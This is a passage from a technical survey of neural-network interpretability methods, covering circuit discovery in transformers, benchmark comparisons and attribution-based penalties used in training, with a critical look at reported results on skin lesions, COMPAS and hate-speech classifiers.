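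Hsu and colleagues first compared the circuits with those that people had found by hand. They measured agreement by ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen head from the manual circuit ranks above a randomly chosen head from outside it. CD-T averaged 97% across the three tasks, where random rankings would give 50%. It took seconds, while ACDC often took hours and was no more accurate. EAP was about as fast as CD-T and slightly less accurate on IOI and greater-than. They did not test EAP-IG, saying that it performs about as well as EAP on these tasks and takes longer.

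Manual circuits are an imperfect standard, since finding a head that people overlooked counts as a mistake. The reference list for IOI may also contain an error. It includes head 0 of layer 11, whereas the paper's text names head 10 of that layer as a Negative Name Mover. If this is more than a misprint, the comparison counted a correct result from CD-T as a mistake.

The other main measure was faithfulness:

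f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the task's measure, M is the full model, C is the circuit with all other heads replaced by their averages, and ∅ is the model with every head replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs like the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than having no heads at all. Values above 1 are possible if the circuit leaves out heads that work against the answer.

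CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than EAP on all three tasks, but manual circuits were more faithful than CD-T circuits of the same size. The best CD-T circuits contained 5.5% of the heads for greater-than and 31.3% for docstring completion. For IOI, the best circuit contained 0.4% of all combinations of head and position, which is not comparable with the other two figures because each combination is a smaller unit than a head.

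The abstract also describes the circuits as "80% more faithful than random circuits". The 80% is the threshold in a test where a CD-T circuit had to be more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, not the size of the difference in faithfulness. The CD-T circuits passed even when the random circuits contained up to about 60% of the model for IOI and greater-than, and up to 80% for docstring completion. This rules out luck, but the test is fairly easy because a random circuit fails if it lacks even one essential head.

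High faithfulness can hide many wrong answers, as the scores for the best circuits show:

| | Greater-than, measure | Greater-than, correct | Docstring, measure | Docstring, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.817 | 99.2% | 3.661 | 100% |
| Manual circuit | 0.768 | 98.9% | 2.884 | 54% |
| Manual circuit with three more heads | – | – | 3.524 | 66% |
| CD-T circuit | 0.761 | 98.1% | 3.235 | 57% |

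For docstring completion, the measure is the logit of the right variable name minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. With all heads removed it is −2.095, so the CD-T circuit has a faithfulness of 5.330/5.756, or 0.93. Yet it gets only 57% of the prompts right. The circuit matches the model's average margin fairly well while failing on many individual prompts. (The paper lists −2.095 for greater-than as well, which must be a mistake, because a difference between two probabilities can't be below −1.)

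These experiments cover only attention heads, and every circuit kept all of the model's feed-forward layers, which do part of the calculation. The models were tiny even for 2024, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to tune settings such as the number of heads to add per round. They describe CD-T as needing no hand-crafted examples, but the averages for IOI come from comparison prompts that Wang and colleagues had carefully designed. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) presents a version that works without such prompts and uses it to adapt models to languages with little training data.

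### How much a circuit depends on the way researchers look for it

A circuit is the part of a model that remains after the other components are removed, so the result depends on how they are removed. Hsu and colleagues usually replaced heads with their average activations. When they used zeros instead, the circuits were less faithful on greater-than and docstring completion and about the same on IOI. Using zeros is more drastic because it also removes what a head contributes on every prompt of that kind.

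The comparison prompt also affects which behavior the circuit explains. If it replaces "Mary" with a random name, the circuit contains the parts of the model that make it score "Mary" above that name. Swapping "Mary" and "John" instead finds the parts that determine which of the two people in the sentence the model names. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore fix a comparison prompt for every example in their benchmark, *MIB*.

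Circuits also depend on which examples researchers average over. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed IOI with sequence completion in different proportions, and removed each edge of GPT-2 directly to avoid relying on gradients. The circuit found from IOI alone scored 0.14 for faithfulness on sequence completion, and the circuit found from sequence completion alone scored −0.15 on IOI. A half-and-half mixture produced one circuit that scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion. So if a dataset contains two kinds of problem that the model solves differently, researchers could find a single faithful circuit and wrongly conclude that the model uses one mechanism.

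Different search methods also find different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the edges that ACDC and EAP-IG selected in five models. In the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, 60% of the edges in at least one of the two circuits were in both. In the largest, which has 1.4 billion, only 28% were. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed many more edges to be about as faithful.

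Two different circuits can also be equally faithful. In the example with two heads that each contribute 1, a circuit with either head gives the full output. A highly faithful circuit is sufficient for the task under the chosen kind of removal, but it may not be the only such circuit, and the model may not always use it.

### Benchmarks since 2025

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares search methods under the same conditions. It covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, using GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark measures each method's faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots the results as a curve.

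The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A set of circuits with a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size would have a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. The high CPR would mean that the circuits are good at the task, but the high CMD would mean that they do not behave like the model. CMD is therefore the better guide for explaining the model's behavior.

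The table gives the CMD for several methods. The last column shows how well each method ranks the edges of a known circuit above the other edges in a small network trained to contain that circuit. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | IOI, Llama 3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | not tested | not tested | 0.28 |
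| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG on the inputs did best on average across all tasks. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen and on the known circuit, where it scored below random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow, and that testing edges one at a time is a poor predictor of what happens when many are removed. Average activations did worse than activations from the comparison prompt on GPT-2, but the benchmark removes edges using the comparison prompt, which favors methods that do the same.

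CD-T is not in the benchmark's published results or in those of a 2025 competition that used the benchmark. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) proposes another method and tests it with the same scores, but compares it only with EAP and EAP-IG. The claim that CD-T outperforms other methods therefore rests on the three small tasks. CD-T might also be at a disadvantage on MIB, which counts including a head as including all of its outgoing edges. On IOI with GPT-2, the version of EAP that selects whole components had a CMD of 0.38, compared with 0.03 for the version that selects edges.

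The competition produced further evidence that individual scores are unstable. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that one team found that EAP-IG gave some edges a positive score on some samples of a task and a negative score on others. Discarding these edges helped the team achieve some of the lowest CMD scores, although its CMD on multiple-choice questions with Llama was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG on the inputs. Another team raised the CPR on IOI with GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43 by combining several methods.

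For now, it is sensible to run more than one method and compare the results. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package, makes this easier by including CD-T alongside EAP and EAP-IG, with EAP-IG as the recommended default. Heads that two methods with different assumptions both select are a better place to start than heads that only one method selects.

### Tracing routes with Unpack

CD-T finds heads but does not show whether one head affects another through queries, keys or values. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduces Unpack, which tracks this. Like LRP, Unpack passes the logit backward to the input words, but it also records the components along the way. A single calculation therefore gives scores for words, components and the routes between them.

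Unpack holds the attention weights and neuron activations at their actual values, as DecompX does with attention. It still traces what produced those weights, by splitting each head's credit into equal thirds for the components that formed its queries, keys and values. This captures influence through the queries, which CD-T's rules mostly leave in γ. But the equal split is also a convention, and it applies even to a head whose values matter far more than its queries.

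Passing credit backward becomes unstable when large contributions cancel out. If two components contribute 5 and −4 to a total of 1, dividing in proportion would give them shares of 500% and −400%, and these would grow at every layer. Unpack instead divides by at least 80% of the sum of the absolute values. Here that is 7.2, giving shares of 69% and −56%. This keeps the scores within reasonable limits, but they no longer add up to the full amount.

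On IOI, Unpack recovered three connections that Wang and colleagues had established by patching. Chen and colleagues traced the queries of the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small and found that the strongest source was typically an S-Inhibition head. When they traced the keys of the same heads, S-Inhibition heads had a median rank of only 10. The method also works on larger models. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component influenced later layers, then cut its connection to those layers. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the score and the resulting damage ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

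The results also show that a large contribution need not matter for the task. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, including prompts in which no name was repeated. In contrast, heads from the known circuit in the third to seventh layers appeared among the sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name was repeated. The first layer seems to act like a bias, adding something the model needs for any sentence. CD-T should be less prone to this problem because it subtracts a head's average before measuring anything. However, both methods need suitable comparison prompts to tell which contributions matter for the task, and not every task has such prompts.

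### Testing every combination of removals

The standard faithfulness test removes everything outside the circuit at once, so it can miss components that cancel out. If one head outside the circuit adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged and the circuit looks complete. Removing only one would change the logit by 3.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They count a part as unimportant for an input only if removing it together with any selection of the other unimportant parts, completely or partially, leaves the output unchanged. In the example, both heads would count as important. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers search for the most damaging one by gradient ascent, adjusting how much of each part to remove in whatever way increases the error most.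 They also test random combinations.

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), divides each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, without assuming that attention heads are the right units. It trains these pieces so that few of them matter for any given input. In a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the pieces in the attention layers usually spanned several heads. If this is also true of larger models, a circuit made of whole heads will include computations unrelated to the task and capture only part of others. The researchers also used the pieces to edit the model by hand, changing how it predicts emoticons.

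VPD requires considerable compute because it has to train a decomposition of the complete model, while CD-T can analyze a trained model in seconds. The evidence for VPD on language so far comes from one small model, but its test does not depend on how the parts were found. One could apply the same search to the heads outside a CD-T circuit to check whether the circuit's faithfulness depends on removing them all at once.

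### From full accounts to practical uses

Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but now prioritizes research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less and monitoring their activations matters more. Another is the need to investigate cases where models have misbehaved. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

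Cammarata is more optimistic about detailed explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. His working hypothesis is that most neurons are understandable, even in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits directly. If he is right, methods that follow contributions between a network's existing components are more promising than the change of priorities suggests.

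### What circuits and input attributions are good for

An input attribution explains one prediction in terms of inputs that a user can read and change. Someone who finds that a loan decision depended on a postcode, or a diagnosis on a sticking plaster, can object without knowing anything about attention heads. Methods such as SPEX also work on closed models.

A circuit usually describes how a model handles a whole type of prompt. It can show a developer where to intervene, for example by switching off heads that respond to a spurious feature, and the change applies to every future prompt. It can also show whether two models solve a task with similar parts. Finding a circuit requires access to the model's activations, a task with a clear measure and, for most methods, comparison prompts. These requirements are much easier to meet for "Mary and John" than for a long conversation. CD-T outputs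 a list of heads, and the user still has to work out what each one does.

Unpack's results on IOI show how the two can complement each other. When Chen and colleagues traced the model's preference for the repeated name over the correct one, the first occurrence of the repeated name received 22% of the positive credit and the second received 7%. An attribution alone can't explain why the same name receives so much less credit the second time. The routes inside the model provide a reason, because the S-Inhibition heads read from the second occurrence and suppress the name. One can check this explanation by patching those heads and seeing whether the model starts to answer "John".

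## Penalizing explanations during training

An attribution can show that a skin-cancer classifier relies on sticking plasters in the images, but it doesn't fix the classifier. One fix is an explanation penalty, which adds the attributions to the training loss so that relying on the plasters increases the loss.

### The loss

Training normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce its prediction error L. An explanation penalty adds a second term:

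total loss = L(f(x), y) + λ × D(attributions, targets)

Here f(x) is the network's prediction, y is the correct label, and D measures how far the attributions are from targets set by a person. The number λ controls the weight of this second term. The target attribution for a plaster would be zero.

Suppose two networks both classify a photograph of a harmless lesion correctly. In the first, the logit for "benign" is 4 higher than the logit for "malignant", with 3 coming from the plaster and 1 from the lesion. In the second, the difference is 3, all from the lesion. The usual prediction error is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is 0.02 for the first network and 0.05 for the second, so ordinary training favors the network that uses the plaster. If D is the absolute difference and λ is 0.1, the plaster's contribution adds 0.3 to the first network's loss, bringing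 it to 0.32, while the second's stays at 0.05. Any λ above about 0.01 would favor the second network.

### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalize the slope of the output with respect to inputs that should not matter. Their method, RRR, adds this term to the loss:

λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ)²

The sums run over training examples n, input features i and classes k, and p is the predicted probability. The mask A is 1 for features that should be irrelevant and 0 for all others. Ross and colleagues also considered rewarding large slopes for relevant features, but had no way to know how large those slopes should be.

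Using the logarithm keeps the penalty strong when the network is confident. With two classes and a probability of 99%, the slope of the probability is only 1% of the slope of the logit, while the slope of the summed logarithms is 98% of the logit's slope.

Their main test was Decoy MNIST, handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. After the researchers penalized the slopes inside the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on ordinary MNIST.

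Choosing λ is difficult because the validation data usually contain the same misleading clue, so a network that relies on it will still score well. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal.

They also suggest a procedure for when nobody knows which features are spurious. After training a network, one marks the features with the largest slopes as forbidden, trains another network, and repeats. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy. A person still has to decide which of the resulting networks uses sensible features.

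RRR has the same weakness as other methods based on slopes. In the earlier example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope at x = 2 is zero even though the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. A network could therefore depend on a spurious feature without penalty, as long as its response to that feature is flat at the training examples.

### Expected gradients

Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging slopes along a path, but doing that at every training step is very slow. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replace the fixed path with random samples:

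EGᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Here the baseline x′ is a randomly chosen training example, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. In the flat example, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, a single sample gives 2 if α is below one half and 0 otherwise. The average is 1, the correct change in output. One sample per training step is enough in practice, because the errors average out over many steps. Choosing baselines at random from the training data also removes the need to pick a fixed one, such as an all-black picture.

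Erion and colleagues used the method for a wider range of penalties, none of which requires a target for any particular feature. One penalizes differences between the attributions of neighboring pixels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this penalty more than doubled a network's accuracy on very noisy images but lowered its accuracy on clean ones from 93% to 85%.

### Using CD scores in the penalty

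CDEP, the method that Rieger and colleagues developed from CD, can penalize the score of a whole group of features. Its extra term is

λ Σᵢ Σ_S ‖β(xᵢ, S) − t(xᵢ, S)‖₁

The sums run over the training examples i and the feature groups S chosen for each one. β is the group's CD score, t is its target, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between them. Rieger and colleagues first pass the CD scores through a softmax. To make a network ignore a plaster, researchers can mark its pixels as a group and set that group's target to zero.

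CDEP also simplifies the calculus. Training changes each weight according to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, so if the loss already contains a slope, training needs the slope of a slope. For a network with a single weight, F = tanh(wx), a gradient penalty uses

∂F/∂x = w(1 − F²)

and training has to differentiate this again, with respect to w:

∂²F/∂w∂x = (1 − F²)(1 − 2wxF)

CD computes its scores during the forward pass. Here the score of x is tanh(wx), so training needs only the first derivative, x(1 − F²).

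Ross and colleagues applied gradient penalties to ReLU networks without trouble, even though Rieger and colleagues say such penalties require every part of the network to be twice differentiable. When the unit is on, the slope of v × ReLU(wx) with respect to x is vw, so training can reduce the slope by shrinking either weight.

### Memory and frozen layers

Gradient penalties also have to keep the activations and gradients of every layer in memory. Rieger and colleagues estimate that this more than doubles memory use, whereas CDEP adds only a small constant amount. Their own measurements on a small network for Decoy MNIST don't support this:

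| | No penalty | CDEP | RRR | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per pass through the data | 4.7 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 17.8 |
| Peak memory (GB) | 0.027 | 0.068 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

CDEP used the most memory, presumably because it carries β and γ through every layer in addition to the ordinary activations. When Erion and colleagues trained all of VGG-16, a larger network, on the skin photographs, CDEP again used more memory than both gradient methods and was slower. The graphics card could handle only four photographs at a time with CDEP, fewer than with the other two methods.

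CDEP does have an advantage when one trains only the last few layers of a network and freezes the rest, a common way to adapt an existing network to a new task. The frozen layers always produce the same β and γ for a given photograph and patch, so one can compute these values once and store them, while a gradient penalty requires backpropagating through the frozen layers to the pixels at every training step. Erion and colleagues agree that CDEP is probably more efficient here if it needs to score only a few groups.

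### Skin photographs with colored patches

In their main experiment, Rieger and colleagues froze all but the last layers of a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, and trained those last layers to tell 19,372 benign lesions from 2,282 malignant ones. To find the plasters, a program divided each photograph into regions of similar color and marked those that differed clearly from typical white skin. On patients with darker skin, this rule might mark the skin itself. The target attribution for each marked region was zero.

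The table gives AUC and F1 scores, averaged over three runs. The AUC is the chance that a random malignant lesion gets a higher cancer score than a random benign one. The F1 score is high only if the network finds most of the cancers and raises few false alarms.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all photographs | F1, all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
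| No penalty, patched photographs left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best on every measure, but the gains were small. On test photographs without patches, it raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89, and leaving the patched photographs out of training gave half that gain. The standard deviations were as high as 0.006 for AUC and 0.012 for F1, so CDEP's lead over this simpler approach is not much larger than the variation between runs. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that removing a known spurious feature from the data is generally more effective than penalizing it. In this experiment penalizing did slightly better, perhaps because the network could still learn from the lesions in the patched photographs.

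The comparison with RRR is not fair. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use batches of only 16 photographs with RRR, and training broke down at higher learning rates, so they could not test many other settings. RRR performed much worse than no penalty at all, probably more because of these settings than because of gradient penalties themselves. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) later found that CDEP did not beat RRR on the same kind of photographs when CDEP started without a pre-trained network. Rieger and colleagues left out expected gradients, saying the method was too slow and used too much memory. Erion and colleagues dispute this, and suggest that the CDEP experiments may have used far more than one sample per step.

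A penalty also covers only the features someone has thought of. Rieger and colleagues noticed that rulers appeared in roughly 13% of the cancer photographs and 5% of the benign ones, because doctors often photograph a suspicious lesion next to a ruler. Networks trained with and without CDEP had both learned this clue.

### Digits with misleading colors

In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own color in the training images, and the colors are reversed in the test images. A network trained without a penalty got 0.2% of the test images right, far below the 10% that guessing would give, so it was evidently classifying digits by color.

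A single pixel shows the color of a digit but not its shape. Rieger and colleagues therefore used CDEP to push the scores of individual pixels toward zero, while leaving groups of pixels free to contribute. To save time, they penalized only a random sample of pixels in each batch. The table shows the test accuracy, averaged over 30 runs, together with their results on Decoy MNIST:

| Dataset | No penalty | CDEP | RRR | Expected gradients |
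|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.2% | 31.0% | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

All three penalties work on Decoy MNIST, where the spurious square is always in a corner, separate from the digit. Only CDEP helps on ColorMNIST, where every pixel of the digit has the misleading color and is also part of the useful shape. The gradient for a pixel includes its interactions with other pixels, so a gradient penalty suppresses both color and shape information. Expected gradients reached 10% accuracy only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image.

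This is the best evidence that scoring groups can make a penalty more useful. Still, 31% accuracy is very low for MNIST, where simple networks usually exceed 95%, and converting the images to grayscale would solve the problem. The experiment measures reliance on color, and Rieger and colleagues describe it as a toy example.

### Misleading words in film reviews

Rieger and colleagues next altered the SST film reviews so that certain words revealed the label, and trained an LSTM on them. In one version, they inserted "text" into every positive review and "video" into every negative one. In another, they changed the articles so that "a" appeared only in positive reviews and "the" only in negative ones, which affected 27% of the reviews. They did the same with "she" and "he", which occur in only 2%. With CDEP, they set the target attribution for these words to zero.

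| Planted clue | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| "text" and "video" | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "a" and "the" | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" and "he" | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The test reviews did not contain the planted pattern. For the pronouns, the table includes only test reviews with "she" or "he", since accuracy on the others did not change. The improvements are much larger than the variation between runs, but accuracy did not fully recover. The LSTM in the ACD experiments, trained on unaltered reviews, had an accuracy of 86.2%. The researchers didn't test RRR or expected gradients on these data, so the results do not show whether CD scores are better than gradients for text.

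### Making race more important

CDEP can also raise a feature's score. Rieger and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in the United States, where the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. They compared black and white defendants on what they call the wrongful conviction rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the network would have recommended for jail.

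| Training | Accuracy | Wrongful rate, black | Wrongful rate, white |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.8% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Race hidden | 68.5% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| CDEP, race more important | 68.8% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Hiding race left most of the gap because other inputs, such as age, also differ between the two groups. If one group is younger on average, a network that assigns higher risk to younger people will recommend jail for more of that group's members, including those who would not reoffend, even without race as an input.

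If the network does use race, it can learn that the same record predicts different reoffending rates in different groups. Suppose people with a certain record reoffend 60% of the time in one group and 45% in the other. A network that can't tell the groups apart might estimate 55% for everyone with this record and recommend jail for all of them, while one that can would recommend jail only for the first group.

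The rates fell for both groups. The gap between them was 25 percentage points without a penalty, 21 with race hidden and 19 with CDEP. With five runs and a standard deviation of 4 points in the rate for black defendants, the difference between 21 and 19 could be chance. A network can also lower both rates by recommending jail less often, and ruling this out would require knowing how many reoffenders each network missed.

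### Group names in hate-speech detection

The sampling scores that Jin and colleagues developed from CD and occlusion can serve as penalties too. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used SOC scores to correct BERT models that treated words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black" as signs of hate speech. One such model flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa. The researchers added this penalty:

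α Σ φ(w)²

where φ(w) is the SOC score of a group name w, the sum runs over the group names in the text, and α has the same role as λ above.

SOC suits this task because it averages a word's effect over many contexts. The penalty reduces a name's average effect, but the model can still learn that a name combined with an insult is hateful. Deleting the names from the data would prevent it from learning such combinations.

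Kennedy and colleagues trained models on posts from Gab, a social network with many far-right users, and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They measured F1 on new posts from the same site. They also tested the models on New York Times articles that contained the group names. These articles should contain no hate speech except in quotations, so errors on them are false alarms. The results are averages over ten runs:

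| Method | Gab, F1 | Gab model on news | Stormfront, F1 | Stormfront model on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.9 | 77.8% | 55.4 | 92.3% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% | 54.6 | 92.5% |
| Occlusion penalty | 64.1 | 89.4% | 53.8 | 95.4% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% | 55.6 | 93.9% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1% | 55.0 | 95.4% |

On Gab, the stronger SOC penalty reduced false alarms as much as deleting the names did, and it lowered F1 less. The weaker penalty reduced false alarms less but gave the highest F1. Words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" also became more important to the model. The SOC penalty made training about four times slower but needed only 7% more memory.

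Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) reran the experiments in *Reproducibility Report* and reproduced only some of these gains. On Gab, the weaker SOC penalty again raised F1 and accuracy on the news articles. On Stormfront, accuracy on the articles was 90.9% with the stronger penalty and 91.9% without a penalty. Accuracy varied between runs by more than this difference, so the penalty may have had no effect there.

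Researchers still use such penalties for text. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) penalizes the sum of the squared attributions of suspicious words, much as Kennedy and colleagues did. It also tries a second term that trains the network to represent each text and an altered version of it similarly. When the training and test texts differed most, the attribution penalty worked best without this second term. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) extends gradient penalties to language by replacing spurious words with others from the same list and computing the penalty on the altered text.

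### Scoring frequencies instead of pixels

All of these penalties work only if someone can identify the relevant words or pixels. In many scientific images, a single pixel means little, and researchers think in terms of other quantities, such as the amount of fine or coarse detail. *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (Singh, Ha and colleagues, 2020) introduced transformation importance (TRIM), which produces attributions for such quantities without retraining the network.

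If T converts an image x into the new quantities s, and T⁻¹ converts them back, TRIM explains the combined function

f′(s) = f(T⁻¹(s))

Any attribution method can then score the entries of s. For example, if a network subtracts the second pixel of a two-pixel image from the first, and the pixels have values 3 and 1, they score 3 and −1. One can also describe the image by the average of the pixels, 2, and half their difference, 1. The average then scores 0 and the half-difference scores 2, so the network evidently responds only to contrast.

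Scoring a band of frequencies with CD takes little extra work. One filters the image to keep only that band, then uses the result as the initial β and the rest of the image as the initial γ.

Singh and colleagues tested TRIM on artificial data in which the label depended on one randomly chosen frequency. CD failed to rank this frequency highest in 0.4% of cases, compared with 4.0% for SHAP and 4.2% for integrated gradients. This is a favorable result for CD, but the network was small and the label didn't depend on interactions between frequencies.

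They then studied a network that estimates how much matter the universe contains from simulated maps of its distribution. Such a network might rely on flaws in the simulation, which would make it useless for real observations. TRIM showed that the network relied most on details roughly the size of galaxy clusters, which are known to be sensitive to the amount of matter. It relied less on the finest details, where the simulation is least reliable.

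### Distilling a network into wavelets

Adaptive wavelet distillation (AWD) uses an attribution penalty to build a simpler model while leaving the network unchanged. A wavelet is a short wave-like pattern. By shifting and stretching it, one can describe a signal as a sum of such patterns at different places and scales, each multiplied by a coefficient. Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, search for the wavelet shape that minimizes

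reconstruction error + wavelet error + λ Σ |attribution of each coefficient|

The first term ensures that the coefficients preserve the original signal. The second enforces the mathematical conditions for a wavelet and favors small coefficients. The third uses TRIM to score the coefficients and favors wavelet shapes for which only a few coefficients matter to the network. Ha and colleagues used gradients as the attribution method, so AWD does need second derivatives. They left using CD scores in AWD to future work.

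They first applied AWD to a problem in cell biology. Cells take in material through small pits coated with a protein called clathrin, but some attempts fail. An LSTM predicted success from the brightness of the clathrin over time, with an R² of 0.237. Ha and colleagues replaced it with a linear model that uses 30 wavelet coefficients. With a standard wavelet, the R² was 0.197. With the AWD wavelet, it was about 10% higher than the LSTM's, or roughly 0.26, and predictions were over 200 times faster. In their 2021 review, Singh and colleagues report that the R² was only 0.231 without the attribution term, so the information from the LSTM improved the predictions. All these models leave about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

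The learned wavelet responds to a slow rise in brightness followed by a sharp drop. This matches what biologists expect when a pit forms and the cell then quickly takes the pit's coat apart.

For the maps of matter, AWD produced small filters that detect bright peaks. A simple model based on counting these peaks had an average error of 0.0103, compared with 0.0116 for the neural network and 0.0126 for the best standard filter. Cosmologists had already used similar filters to find peaks, which makes it more plausible that the network had learned something physical.

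## Whether a lower score means less reliance

The argument for explanation penalties is that an attribution measures how much a network relies on a feature, so training the network to lower the attribution makes it rely on the feature less. Rieger and colleagues say that this assumes "a truthful explanation method". A network relies on a feature if removing or changing the feature would change the output, and that can happen even when the attribution is zero.

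### Zero scores for features that matter

RRR misses features whose effect has levelled off, as in the earlier example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The same happens with F(x) = tanh(10x) at x = 1. Removing x lowers the output from almost exactly 1 to 0, but the slope there is only about 0.00000008. RRR's use of logarithms compensates for flatness in the final softmax, but not for a flat function earlier in the network.

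A slope penalty can even increase reliance. Suppose F = tanh(wx), with w and x both equal to 1. The slope with respect to x is 0.42, and removing x changes the output by 0.76. At this point the slope falls as w rises, so the penalty by itself pushes w up. Once w reaches 10, the slope is almost zero, but removing x changes the output by almost 1.

CD gets this example right because it gives x a score of tanh(10), or about 1, but it can fail at a ReLU. Suppose a unit receives −2 from the chosen group and 3 from everything else, so it outputs 1. The later CD rule gives the group a score of ReLU(−2) = 0, yet removing the group raises the output from 1 to 3. A penalty that pushes the score toward zero is already satisfied, and small changes to the weights don't affect it because the ReLU is flat at −2. The older averaging rule would give −1, which has the right sign but is half the size of the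 effect.

A sticking plaster could act this way in a skin-cancer classifier by lowering the activation of a unit that responds to signs of melanoma. In a real network, a plaster affects many units, and its effect on some of them would probably make its score nonzero. The examples prove that a network can rely on a feature that scores zero, but only experiments can show how often this matters.

### Between the training examples

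A penalty also acts only on the training examples. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane. They wanted it to use the horizontal coordinate and ignore the vertical one, so they penalized the slope of its output in the vertical direction. The slope became nearly zero at the training points, but the class boundary curved between them, so moving a point straight up or down could still change its predicted class.

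Strong weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and its function smooth, straightened the boundary. Heo and colleagues prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models. Unless the model is very smooth, its prediction can change with the irrelevant feature even if the slope is zero at every training point. Too much smoothing also weakens the response to useful features.

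They suggest changing the irrelevant features during training and requiring the right answer anyway:

total loss = L(f(x), y) + α × max L(f(x + ε), y)

Here ε can alter only the features that someone has marked as irrelevant, and only up to a set limit. The maximum is over all such changes, so the network trains on the most damaging one. Neither version of this method needs an attribution. One searches for the most damaging change by gradient steps, and the other calculates a guaranteed bound on the outputs for all allowed changes.

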